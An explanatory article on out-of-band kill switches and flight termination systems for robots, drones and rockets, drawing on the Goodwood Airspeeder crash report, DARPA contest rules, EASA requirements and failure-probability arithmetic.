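# Out-of-band override channels: stopping robots and drones through a separate receiver

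## What an out-of-band override is

An out-of-band override is a command that stops a robot or drone without relying on the controller that normally runs it. The command travels over a separate transmitter and receiver from the normal control link. People who work with these machines mostly call it a kill switch or a wireless emergency stop (E-stop). The equivalent on rockets and some unmanned aircraft is the flight termination system, which is used only to end the flight and works independently of the flight controller.

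Several American proposals in 2026 concerned kill switches for AI models, which differ from out-of-band overrides. The bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Such a system runs on many computers at once, often in several data centres, with "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. A robot or drone, by contrast, has one body, and all its motor power must pass through a few wires.

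Most robots and drones have sensors that measure where the machine is and how it is moving. A controller, a computer running control software, compares those measurements with the assigned course or task and sends commands to the actuators (the motors and brakes). An operator sends instructions over a control link, usually radio. A stop command sent over that link is an in-band command. It travels with the operator's other instructions, and the machine stops only if the radio receives it, the software is still running and interprets it correctly, and the controller then sends the right signals to the motors. Operators often need to stop a machine quickly because one of these steps is already failing.

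*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), an accident report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a 95 kg drone with four propellers, a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft. Its pilot flew it over a 915 MHz radio link. If the link failed, the onboard controller froze the throttle at its last setting and used motion sensors to level the aircraft. The drone would then keep flying, and no stop command sent over 915 MHz could reach it. It had no satellite positioning or return-home function, and its only backup was a kill switch.

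### The chain from decision to motion

An override is a chain of steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. Somebody decides to stop the machine, a transmitter sends the command, a radio link carries it, and a receiver on the machine picks it up. The receiver then acts at the interruption point, the place in the machine where the override takes effect, and this changes the machine's motion.

On the Airspeeder, the pilot was to decide when to stop the drone. If he lost contact and could not regain it, he was to repeat "kill" over the voice radio, and a spotter would then type a command into a laptop. A transmitter hanging from the laptop by its USB cable would send the command at 433 MHz to a receiver on the drone. The receiver had its own battery and would open a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the flight controller's power supply. Without power, the controller would stop sending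 commands to the four motors, which would stop, and the drone would fall.

On 4 July 2019, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England, a pilot lost control of a drone a little over a minute after take-off, in front of about 200 guests. The colleague beside him operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. According to the pilot, the crew had tested the kill switch successfully before the flight.

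European rules require an independent override for some classes of drone. This one had its own frequency, battery and receiver, but the builders had put the kill switch and the flight controller in the same box, which had holes in its sides for the cables. One knock or splash of water could therefore disable both systems, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The day before the crash, the builders had taken the box out of a sister aircraft after a hard landing. AAIB investigators found in the wreckage that the relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board, and the loss of either would have disabled the switch. After they reattached both, it worked in every test.

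### Missed stops and false stops

The Goodwood failure was a missed stop, which occurs when somebody triggers the override and the machine does not stop. The opposite error is a false stop, when a fault, a mistake or an attack stops the machine when it should have kept running. Better parts and workmanship reduce both errors. The Airspeeder had plenty of room for improvement there, because its kill switch sat on a prototyping board full of loose jumper wires, and the failure of any one wire could disable the switch. Once parts and workmanship are good, measures against one error tend to increase the other.

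The Airspeeder's relay, for example, was closed at rest, so the flight controller kept its power even if the kill switch had none. A flat battery in the kill switch would not bring down a healthy drone, but it would leave the drone flying without a working override. Nobody on the ground would know, because the kill switch sent no signal back. If the builders had instead wired the relay to stay closed only while the kill switch supplied it with current, a flat battery would have cut power to the controller at once. This would have prevented the drone from flying on with a dead kill switch, but a loose wire in the kill switch could then have crashed it.

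People face the same trade-off when they decide whether to trigger the override. Let *M* be the harm if an out-of-control machine does not stop, *F* the harm of stopping a healthy one, and *p* the operator's estimate of the probability that control is lost. If the override works, the expected harm is *pM* from holding back and (1 − *p*)*F* from stopping, so stopping is better when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a runaway is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the operator should act on a suspicion of 1 per cent, and at that level 99 stops in every 100 will be false. An operator who waits for more certainty to avoid these false stops will miss some real runaways.

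A drone also travels further while the spotter waits to stop it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the company that built and flew the drone had agreed to limit the Goodwood display to a height of about 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. A drone that lost power at those limits would hit the ground 2.02 seconds later and 22 metres further on, and every second of delay before that would add 11 metres. The AAIB calculated that the spotter had to act within 2.1 seconds to bring the drone down inside the 45-metre safety buffer. European guidance published later that year assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds, which leaves almost no time to check whether the fault is real. Yet the written procedure had the pilot call out the loss of signal, the spotters look for people in the way, and the pilot move closer to try to regain the connection, all before anyone said "kill". Those steps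 protect against a false stop, but it is hard to see how they fit into 2.1 seconds.

### Pause, controlled stop, landing and power removal

How serious a false stop is depends on the kind of stop. A pause halts the machine but leaves its systems running so it can resume. A controlled stop brakes the machine in an orderly way. The equivalent for an aircraft is landing, and both require something on board that can still steer. Power removal doesn't require this, because it cuts energy to the actuators and lets friction and gravity stop the machine.

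The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for industrial machinery. Category 0 immediately removes power from the actuators, which Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes as an uncontrolled stop. In category 1, the machine brakes under control with its power still on, then loses power once it has stopped. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page for users of the company's robot arms, explains that in category 2 the machine also stops under control but the drives keep their power afterwards. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by a sensor manufacturer, only categories 0 and 1 are allowed for a shutdown in the event of danger.

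One advantage of a category 0 stop for an out-of-band override is that it needs only a switch in the power line, which works whatever state the controller is in. A category 1 stop is gentler, but something has to manage the braking. If the machine's own controller does this, the override again depends on the part that may have failed, unless a separate timer cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the machine has braked.

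An out-of-band override does not in itself make the stopped machine safe. A wheeled robot on level ground usually rolls to a halt when it loses power, but some machines are dangerous without power, most obviously a drone in flight. The Civil Aviation Authority calculated that the Airspeeder, falling from 20 metres, would hit the ground at 19.8 metres per second with 18,700 joules of energy. The authority's staff had noted before the flight that using the kill switch meant crashing the aircraft.

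### From rocket ranges to driverless races

Engineers were already working with these problems in 1946, when the US Army began to fire captured German V-2 rockets at White Sands in New Mexico. The V-2 followed a preset course that nobody could correct after launch, so the engineers added an emergency cut-off, a radio signal from the ground that shut off the fuel. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020), they expected it only to slow the rocket and shorten its flight, not to stop it. They needed it on the first launch, on 16 April 1946, when a steering vane broke and the rocket flew erratically. The cut-off ended that flight after 19 seconds. In November another V-2 gyrated violently after take-off and then steadied at only 300 feet. An immediate cut-off could have dropped it on the base's living quarters, so the operators waited until the rocket had passed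 them and then brought it down inside the range.

The best-known failure came on 29 May 1947, when a faulty gyroscope turned a V-2 south high up and near the end of its burn. Cutting off the engine had little or no effect because the rocket had already gained nearly all its speed, so even a perfect radio link would not have helped. The rocket landed 1.5 miles south of Juárez, Mexico, narrowly missing a store of mining explosives. The Army suspended its launches until it had a better safety system. Time's *Safety Man*, a profile of the White Sands flight safety officer, traces his job to this rocket and another that had strayed two weeks earlier.

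American ranges later equipped rockets with command destruct receivers, which have their own batteries and respond to coded radio signals. A safety officer tracks where the rocket would land if its engines stopped. If that point crosses a set line, the officer sends commands that shut down the engines and fire explosive charges to break up the rocket. Explosives also make a false trigger far more dangerous. In June 1951, a V-2 at White Sands carried TNT to break it apart during its descent so that the instruments would survive. The White Sands Missile Range Museum recounts that a short circuit set off the charge when the rocket had risen perhaps six inches.

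A prominent use of separate stop receivers on driverless vehicles was the race that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held across the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, written the year before, required the receiver on every vehicle. DARPA lent each team a transmitter and a receiver so that teams didn't have to build their own wireless stop, and it operated the system during the race. On the route, the vehicles could receive almost no signals except satellite navigation and DARPA's stop signal.

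The receiver had two outputs. In "normal" mode, the vehicle's own computer stopped it promptly with its systems still running, and the vehicle could drive on when DARPA withdrew the signal. In "disable" mode, the receiver's output shut down the main propulsion and anything else necessary to stop the vehicle, such as the fuel pump or the electrical supply. DARPA preferred this output to latch so that nobody could reverse it by radio. It meant to use disable mode only on vehicles that it had disqualified or that had failed to stop in normal mode.

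This arrangement eases the trade-off between the two errors. A mistaken pause does little harm, so the judges could pause a vehicle on slight suspicion and use the harsher stop if its computer did not respond. A pause still carries some risk, however. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that officials paused one vehicle at mile 6 to let a wrecker pass, and that it got stuck on a football-sized rock when it started moving again.

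Later contests differed in how much they let emergency stops depend on the vehicle's own software. One team's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report*, from the 2007 race, describes a purely mechanical emergency stop "with no software in the loop". The rules of the IGVC, a student contest for robot vehicles, also require a hardware-based wireless stop that works at 100 feet or more, and the judges hold the transmitter.

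DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019), written for its underground robot contest, requires every mobile robot heavier than half a kilogram to carry a nine-gram DARPA receiver, in addition to the team's wireless stop and a stop control on the robot. When the receiver picks up DARPA's signal, the voltage on one of its pins goes high and stays high. The robot has to monitor that pin and stop within 30 seconds. The radio is out-of-band, but the stop still depends on the robot's software. If the software that reads the pin has hung, the robot keeps moving even after the signal arrives.

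## Where the override interrupts the machine

A robot's main controller calculates what each motor should do and sends a low-power signal to a motor controller, called an electronic speed controller on small machines. The motor controller then supplies the motor with matching current from the battery. An override can interrupt this path at any stage. Interrupting it closer to the battery means fewer parts have to work for the stop to succeed, but it also leaves fewer parts available to slow the machine gently.

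### Main power

The lowest point at which an override can interrupt the machine is the line from the battery to everything else. *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method* (Morin, Deguire and colleagues, 2011), a US patent, describes a switch there on a tracked robot that carries a machine gun. The operator drives the robot and fires the gun over one radio link. A separate module with its own radio and kill switch communicates with a box on the robot, between the batteries and the robot's circuits. If the box receives the kill command, or if the module's regular messages stop arriving, a relay in the box opens, which stops the tracks and cuts power to the firing circuit.

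A relay that cuts power to the whole machine stops the robot without relying on its controller, software or motor electronics. The stop still depends on the second radio link, a small controller in the override box and the relay itself. The relay has to open while carrying the whole machine's current, which can weld its contacts together.

Cutting the main power also leaves mechanical parts in place. The gun has an ordinary safety button, which the robot's controller pushes with a powered fork when it receives a stop command over the normal link. If the main power is cut, the fork typically stays in its last position, so the safety may still be off when somebody walks up to the robot. Morin and colleagues also describe versions in which the box moves the fork itself or, on a vehicle, applies the parking brake and cuts off the fuel.

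### Power to the flight controller

Marshall and Everson (2019), in *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System*, describe a kill switch that interrupts the wire feeding the flight controller. This wire carries far less current than the motors draw, so the relay can be lighter. They built the system for the US Army Research Laboratory, which wanted one operator to be able to stop any of eight drones flying at once. Each drone carries an air unit with its own battery, radio, microcontroller and relay. The unit doesn't depend on the flight controller, so it works even if the controller has hung.

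The effect of cutting the flight controller's power depends on how the motor controllers react when their signal disappears. In a ground test, Marshall and Everson spun up a drone's rotors and triggered the switch. The flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but the rotors turned for about another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. They thought this delay was probably acceptable. At the speed permitted at Goodwood, however, a drone would cover about 27 metres in that time, and a ground test cannot show how much lift the rotors would still produce.

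The operator can also close the relay again by radio, but this won't save a drone stopped by mistake in mid-air, because the flight controller restarts with its motors locked and the drone crashes. To avoid crashes from false stops, Marshall and Everson made the relay stay closed if the air unit loses power or its radio link. The Goodwood relay worked the same way, but Marshall and Everson's ground station has a light that goes out when a unit stops responding.

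### The signal to the motors

An override can also leave the controller running and interrupt the signals it sends. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a driverless one-fifth-scale truck that weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. The lowest of its three safety layers is a relay in the wire that carries the throttle signal to the speed controller. The relay opens when the operator switches it off from a handheld transmitter, when the radio signal deteriorates or when the truck's electronics lose power. It bypasses the onboard computer, the computer's radios and all its software.

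The speed controller stays connected to the battery, however, so the truck stops only if the controller responds to the missing signal by cutting the current. Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck has no true emergency stop, meaning one that disconnects the actuators' power. The size, cost and power needs of such a system ruled it out. The steering and front brakes have their own signals and keep working. But the speed controller also provides the rear brake and receives the braking command over the throttle wire, so opening the relay removes that command too.

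On the DelftaCopter, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, the safety circuit itself drives the actuators. *Design, Control and Visual Navigation of the DelftaCopter* (2016) describes the aircraft, which De Wagter, Ruijsink and colleagues built for a contest in which drones had to deliver medical supplies 30 km away. The autopilot handles navigation, control and the flight plan. The safety circuit, called the flight termination device, is powered separately. Besides driving the actuators, it checks that the aircraft is inside its permitted area, handles the long-range kill switches and can cut power to the motor if the autopilot hangs. However, a fault in the termination device can bring down the aircraft even when the autopilot is working.

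Stopping the motor may not be enough for a fixed-wing aircraft, because it can glide on. Laughter and Cox, in *AirSTAR Hardware and Software Design for Beyond Visual Range Flight Research*, describe a NASA system in which the aircraft carries a separate termination receiver. When a safety officer triggers it, a switch disconnects the flight computer's commands to the control surfaces and substitutes fixed positions that send the aircraft into a tight spin to the ground.

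The NASA engineers built this switch in programmable logic, a chip whose circuits they configure in advance, so it would work even if both of the flight computer's processors stopped. Unlike a relay that removes power, the switch still needs electrical power and working servos (the small motors that move the control surfaces) to move the surfaces into the spin position.

### Switching to another pilot

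An override can also act at a still higher level, leaving the power and the signal path intact but changing who supplies the commands. AutoRally's middle layer is a switch that connects the steering, throttle and brake either to the computer or to a person with the handheld transmitter. The person can then brake and steer the truck to a safe place, which a relay cannot do. This bypasses the driving software, but it works only if the motor, speed controller and steering still work and the person can see the truck.

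In an earlier version of NASA's system, a safety pilot beside the runway could take control at any time as long as he could see the aircraft. This limited its range to about half a nautical mile and its altitude to about 1,200 feet. The aircraft had to turn so often that researchers had only 20 seconds of straight flight at a time for their experiments. NASA removed the outside pilot to extend the range to a planned 10 nautical miles, so it needed something else that could take control.

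One design uses a commercial autopilot. If the aircraft loses its main radio link, the flight computer signals the autopilot to take over, and the autopilot flies to a set point and circles there counter-clockwise. If the flight computer and the autopilot lose communication with each other, the autopilot takes over by itself and circles clockwise, so people on the ground can tell from the direction where to look for the fault.

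An autopilot that can take control by itself can also do so by mistake. Laughter and Cox report that the project accepted this risk, partly because the termination switch comes after the autopilot's switch in the signal path. The safety officer can therefore still replace the autopilot's signals with the spin positions. A termination switch placed before the autopilot's would have no effect once the autopilot had taken over.

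### A software stop message

The highest interruption point is in the control software. AutoRally's third layer is a message called runstop, which makes the program that commands the truck's actuators stop accepting the computer's driving commands. Any other program on the truck can send runstop, and an operator can send it over Wi-Fi or with a button on a separate box with its own radio. The button stops every AutoRally truck within radio range at once, which would be useful if several were racing together.

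A runstop bypasses only the software that decides how to drive. The onboard computer, its operating system, the program that handles the message and the cable to the motor electronics must all work for the stop to take effect. Like the receiver DARPA lent to teams in its underground contest, the box with the button adds a separate radio but no separate way to stop the machine.

Some designers accept this dependence because they want a gentler stop. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a military swarm in which one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles during an exercise in November 2021. The operator can send an emergency command over a separate channel that makes every aircraft land immediately and disarm (lock its motors off). The command may fail on an aircraft whose flight controller has failed, because landing depends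 on that controller. But a relay in each aircraft would have dropped all 84 wherever they were, even though most were working properly. If a swarm is over people, a false stop of that kind could do more harm than one runaway aircraft.

AutoRally and the NASA aircraft avoid the choice by having more than one interruption point, so the operator can start with the gentle stop, as DARPA's judges could in the desert race. But trying one stop after another takes time, and the harsher stop helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the gentle one.

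### Failsafes in the flight controller's firmware

Many drones have failsafes in their firmware, the software built into the flight controller. A failsafe may land the drone or fly it home when the radio link drops, the battery runs low or the drone leaves its permitted area. These routines handle common problems and usually save the aircraft, but they are a poor substitute for an override because they run on the flight controller and can fail when it does.

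If the controller's processor hangs, the failsafe routine stops too. If the controller's position estimate is 200 metres off, the boundary check uses the same wrong position and may not trigger. If an electrical fault jams the output to one motor, a correct command to land never reaches that motor. The programmed response can also be bad, like the frozen throttle at Goodwood. Marshall and Everson write that drones with software failsafes can still leave their planned area, which is one reason the laboratory wanted a hardware switch.

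Two processors in one flight computer remove some of these shared faults. On NASA's aircraft, experimental code runs on one processor and well-tested flight code runs on the other. If the experimental processor does not reply in time, the aircraft holds its last commands until the pilot switches to the tested code. This protects the aircraft from bugs in the experimental code, but it would not help if the whole computer lost power, and the pilot needs a working radio link to make the switch. NASA kept the autopilot and the termination receiver for when the tested code could not take over or was not enough.

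### The European independence rule

European regulators require remote pilots flying drones under two ready-made risk assessments, PDRA S-01 and S-02, to have a means of ending the flight that is "reliable, predictable and independent from the automatic flight control and guidance system". The way the pilot activates it must be independent too. The means must force the drone down and prevent it from moving sideways under power.

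*Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out one accepted way to meet the requirement. It covers lower-risk operations, mainly with drones up to three metres across, and lets the operator declare that the termination system complies, without a design review by the agency. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has put the same text out for consultation under its own cover.

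To make that declaration, the operator needs a termination system whose onboard part is separate from the flight control system and from anything else that could cause a loss of control. Its receiver must be independent of the one for normal commands, and it must use a different radio band from the control link. If both links use mobile phone networks, EASA recommends two different providers. The ground unit must work even if the normal control unit has failed, and the pilot must be able to detect when the termination system is unavailable. The Goodwood switch sent no signal back, so it would not have met this last requirement. A set of bench, ground and flight tests follows.

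The power supply is the only exception to full separation. EASA reasons that a drone that loses all power will normally crash inside the area set aside for the flight, so the termination system is not needed. This holds for a flat battery but not for a power supply that delivers the wrong voltage, which could disrupt the flight controller and destroy the termination circuit at once. The operator must therefore show that a wrong voltage or reversed polarity would not cause both failures.

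Separation also saves the builder much other work. The underlying airworthiness condition requires that no single failure take the drone beyond its safety buffer. It also requires builders to follow an accepted standard when developing any software that could do so. EASA treats both requirements as met if the termination system is separate. A builder can therefore use flight software of unproven quality, provided that a simple independent circuit can end the flight.

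Parts of the industry thought the proposal was too narrow. In comments in EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, the company Azur Drones argued that builders could end a flight in other ways. The pilot could move the control sticks into a special combination, sending a command over the normal link to brake the motors. Or a sensor could cut motor power when the drone tilted too far for too long. The company also complained that no safety problem in approved operations justified the restrictions.

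EASA replied that it had made the method prescriptive on purpose, so that a simple declaration would be enough. Builders may still try to prove that no single failure can carry their drone out of its area, but they have to do so outside this method. The agency's caution seems reasonable for the stick command, which is in-band and would fail together with the normal link.

CEN, the European standards committee, is preparing a more detailed standard for C5 and C6 drones, two classes that EASA (2019) proposed for flights under Europe's standard scenarios. *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (CEN, 2026) went to a formal vote in April 2026. It sets technical requirements, test methods and pass criteria but does not cover IT security.

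### How shared faults weaken a second stop

Suppose a robot has a normal stop command and an override, and each fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those cases, or once in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both stops, such as the failure of a shared battery. That cause disables both on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of occasions. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each stop, coincide by chance on another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925 occasions, nearly eleven times as often as before.

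If *p* is the probability that each stop fails and *β* is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, the probability that both stops fail is approximately *βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*². When *p* is small, the first term outweighs the second, so better parts help little unless they also remove the shared cause. In the example, halving the unshared failures of both stops lowers the chance that both fail only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 980. Adding a third stop that runs off the same battery would lower the chance that all three fail to about 1 in 999. With two stops, reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

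The European figures rest on the same multiplication. For the lower-risk operations it covers, EASA assumes that a drone tries to leave its permitted area less than once in 1,000 flight hours, and that a termination system that passes the checklist and tests fails less than once in 100. It multiplies the two to get less than one escape in 100,000 hours. (It gives the second figure per flight hour as well, but the calculation makes sense only if that figure is the chance of failure when somebody triggers the system.)

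The result depends heavily on the separation. If one in 20 of the faults that could let a drone escape also disabled the termination system, a drone that only just met both limits would escape about once in 17,000 hours, nearly six times as often as it would with complete separation.

Even when builders separate the obvious parts, they often leave something shared. The DelftaCopter's two circuits have separate power, but De Wagter and colleagues put both on one circuit board to save weight and avoid connections between boards that could fail. The loose relay and battery lead at Goodwood show why a builder might want fewer connections. But a single crack or short circuit can disable everything on a shared board. Both circuits are also modified versions of the same autopilot design, so a flaw in that design could affect both. NASA's termination switch also shares a box with the aircraft's power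 distribution, because space and wiring were limited.

An override link can fail together with the control link if they share an antenna site or a band. When an aircraft banks, its body can block the signal between its antenna and the ground, and an override antenna mounted next to the control antenna would lose its signal at the same moment. NASA gave each of its four links its own transmitter and antennas so that a single failure would not disable several of them. In the swarm that Taranta and colleagues describe, the emergency channel and the aircraft's normal network both use the 2.4 GHz range. Heavy interference there could block both, and the channel would not meet the European requirement for a separate band.

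If a termination system triggers automatically at a boundary, EASA requires it to take its position from a different system than the one that guides the drone. The two systems can use the same technology, so two satellite receivers would be acceptable, although blocked or jammed satellite signals could leave both without a position.

The operator may also be shared. AutoRally's relay and its switch to human control both depend on one person with one transmitter, and neither helps if that person is looking the wrong way. NASA split the work between a pilot, who flew the aircraft, and a safety officer, who watched its position and decided whether to end the flight. The Army system instead lets one person watch over as many as eight drones. If that person can't tell which drone has gone wrong, the only option left is a switch that stops them all, including the ones working properly.

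## The radio link that carries the stop command

Radio signals fade, batteries run down and machines move out of range, so the designer of an override has to choose what the machine does when its receiver picks up nothing. In a command-to-stop design, the machine runs until a stop message arrives, so a bad link tends to cause missed stops. In a permission-to-run design, the machine runs only while regular messages arrive, so a bad link tends to cause false stops.

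### Command-to-stop and permission-to-run

In a command-to-stop design, the transmitter can stay silent until the operator presses the button. It then sends a stop message, and every later step in the chain has to work at that moment. Until then, the operator can't tell a broken link from a working one unless the designer has added a return signal.

In a permission-to-run design, the transmitter sends a short "run" message several times a second while the operator allows the machine to move. Each valid message restarts a watchdog on the machine, a timer that stops the machine if it runs out. To stop the machine, the operator presses a button that ends the run messages. The transmitter can also send an explicit stop message so that the machine doesn't have to wait for the timer.

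| Fault | Command-to-stop | Permission-to-run |
|---|---|---|
| The signal fades for a few seconds | The machine runs on. A stop command sent in those seconds never arrives unless the transmitter repeats it. | The machine stops when the watchdog runs out. |
| The transmitter's battery dies | The machine runs on, and nobody can stop it by radio. | The machine stops. |
| The machine goes out of range | The machine runs on, and stop commands cannot reach it. | The machine stops, possibly where a restart command cannot reach it either. |
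| The transmitter hangs and repeats its last message | The machine runs on, and no stop command goes out. | The machine runs on, even after the operator presses the button. |

With permission-to-run, most link faults that could otherwise cause a missed stop will instead cause a false stop. That suits a machine that is safe without power, such as the AutoRally truck, whose relay opens when the radio signal deteriorates. Marshall and Everson chose the opposite for the Army's drones, which don't stop when the override link is lost. Their ground station shows the operator that the link is lost, and the operator can still land the drone over the normal control link if that link is working.

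On a command-to-stop link, repeating the command helps it get through brief interference. If each message has an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. But repetition can't help if the transmitter's battery is dead or the machine is out of range, and a runaway machine is more likely to leave range than one working normally.

### The Goodwood accident

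The Airspeeder that flew away at Goodwood had a command-to-stop override. The AAIB report describes weaknesses that both of its radio links had before takeoff. The builders had used a 1-watt control transmitter on all their Australian flights. They told the Civil Aviation Authority that British rules limited them to 25 milliwatts, but investigators later found the transmitter set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the Australian power. British rules don't permit airborne use of such transmitters at 915 MHz at any power.

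The day before the display, the crew checked the control link by taking the control box out of the aircraft and walking it round the edge of the flying area. The signal never fell below four bars out of five. They did not repeat the walk for the kill switch or test whether the aluminium frame shielded the antennas when the box was inside it. The company promised in its safety documents that every spotter would have a kill switch, but on the day there was only one, beside the pilot. The company said that when the crew tested this switch before take-off, the pilot's transmitter sounded its alarm as intended.

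The drone made four passes along the runway at up to 25 metres per second, more than twice the agreed limit. About 65 seconds after take-off, as it began a climbing left turn, it levelled off without a command from the pilot. The kill switch had no effect, and the drone climbed at about 2,000 feet a minute with its throttle frozen.

The pilot told the audience to take cover, and airfield staff warned air traffic control. The drone climbed for more than four minutes, then flipped upside down as it fell. It hit the ground at about 4,500 feet a minute with an energy of 24,800 joules, 875 metres from where it had taken off. The wind was light, and the AAIB thought that a stronger wind could well have carried the drone over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people.

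The AAIB concluded that the drone had lost its control link but could not establish why, though it considered radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system likely. The drone carried no flight recorder, and its control receiver was found in pieces, probably because of the impact. The airfield's navigation beacon was unlikely to have interfered, but the radio regulator confirmed that phone networks and other devices could have been using 915 MHz. The company also investigated and blamed a frequency conflict, probably caused by incorrect radio settings.

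In *A perspective on the Alauda drone crash at Goodwood Festival of Speed*, Williams (2021), a consultant on radio interference, explains how such interference could have arisen. Some mobile phones transmit in the band just below 915 MHz at up to 2 watts, which is 200 times the power of the drone's transmitter, and about 200 guests attended the display. The crew could have surveyed the site when no phone was transmitting nearby. This explanation is plausible, but there is no recording of the radio traffic to confirm it.

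It is also unclear why the kill switch failed. Investigators found the relay and battery lead detached, but these could have come loose in the previous day's hard landing, from vibration in flight, or in the crash. The stop command may also never have reached the drone, as nobody had surveyed the site for interference at 433 MHz. Williams adds that a command sent only once could have coincided with interference, and the AAIB does not discuss whether the laptop repeated it. One of the two small batteries in the control box was never found. Williams wonders whether it was the kill switch's battery and was already missing at take-off, although this is hard to reconcile with the successful ground test.

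The kill switch almost certainly never cut power to the flight controller. A drone with four propellers tumbles within seconds without a working flight controller, and this one stayed level for about four minutes as it climbed. Williams speculates that the motor controllers might have kept the motors turning after the power was cut, but that would not have kept the drone level. Williams notes that the flight controller's power ran through the relay, so the drone would have fallen if the relay had come off completely in flight. This suggests that the relay came off in the crash, unless it came off earlier with its power wires still attached.

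The company's first report to the regulator arrived 48 days after the accident, although the deadline was 72 hours. According to that report, the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed to the AAIB that the sequence of events had been different, and the company could not find out where the report had come from.

The builders had let the drone keep flying after it lost its control link, to give the pilot time to regain it, but they had not calculated the risk of doing so. In their risk assessment, they rated a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but improbable, partly because of the kill switch, and did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too. The AAIB thought it would have been safer to trigger the kill switch automatically as soon as the control link dropped, and preferred a relay that cut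 the power if the kill switch itself failed. These changes would have made the design much closer to permission-to-run.

They would probably have brought the drone down on the airfield, but would not have made the display safe at the speeds flown. A drone that lost power at 25 metres per second and a height of 20 metres would have travelled 50 metres before hitting the ground, and the safety buffer was only 45 metres wide. The drone also flew parts of two passes inside the buffer. The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including that the Civil Aviation Authority require radio survey reports from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link.

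### Where to put the watchdog

A permission-to-run system works only if its timer keeps running when other parts fail. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes robots whose motors are idle by default and stop when the researcher releases a button. In early tests, one robot drove out of range just before the stop command could reach it. Its motor controller kept applying the last message it had received, so the motors kept turning, much like the frozen throttle at Goodwood.

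The researchers then used a watchdog on the motor controller board itself. It shuts down the motors after one second without a message, whatever the last command was, so the robot's software must keep sending commands even when the robot is standing still. After a shutdown, the motors stay locked until a researcher runs a script to reset them. Without this lock, the robot could drive off as soon as the link came back, perhaps with somebody standing in front of it.

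This watchdog detects a lost link, but ordinary drive commands also restart it. If the main computer malfunctions but keeps sending commands, the robot keeps moving. An out-of-band override therefore needs run messages that only its own transmitter sends.

*Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes an autonomous tractor with a watchdog in a separate timer circuit. Unless a signal re-triggers the circuit at least every 128 milliseconds, it switches propulsion from the computer back to the manual pedals. A driver must then press a pedal again to move the tractor, so it halts if nobody is on board. The software disables the signal if one of its critical modules fails, and a remote operator can also disable it. The computer must keep sending the signal to stay in control of propulsion, but the remote operator's stop seems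 to depend on a command reaching the tractor.

### Safety protocols over ordinary networks

Some stop systems send their messages over an ordinary factory network, such as Wi-Fi, which can lose, delay, repeat, misdeliver or corrupt them. The devices at each end run a safety protocol, a set of extra checks that catch these errors. Engineers call the network between them a "black channel" because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the network works. But if the machine's normal commands use the same network, the stop is not fully out-of-band, and a network failure can block both.

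One check is a sequence number, which the sender increases with every message so that the receiver can recognise messages that are missing, repeated or out of order. A sequence number doesn't always reveal a delay. If a Wi-Fi access point holds back five run messages and delivers them in order after the operator has pressed stop, their numbers look correct, and each message could restart the watchdog.

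A protocol can solve this by making the machine request each message. In the safety specification of the OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes communication standards, the receiving device starts its watchdog immediately before it sends a request. Only a response that arrives in time and passes all the checks prevents the watchdog from running out. The messages contain a "monitoring number" that lets the device check their order and the delay, so a response to an old request doesn't count. If the watchdog runs out, the device triggers a safe reaction, and its safety function can use preset safe values instead of the missing data.

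A second check catches altered bits. The sender attaches a checksum calculated from the message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, only about one in four billion randomly scrambled messages would pass. An attacker who forges a message can calculate a valid checksum too, so some protocols add an authentication code that depends on a secret key. The message also contains an address that shows which device it is meant for.

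*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a wireless emergency stop. Each message from the stop device has room for up to 18 bytes of data. It also has one byte that includes a five-bit counter, one byte that identifies the base station and radio slot, a four-byte checksum and a four-byte authentication code.

These checks treat a doubtful message as if it had never arrived, which reduces missed stops but causes more false stops. The OPC Foundation's specification has no retries of its own and relies on the ordinary network software to repeat lost messages. If a repeat arrives too late, the machine stops.

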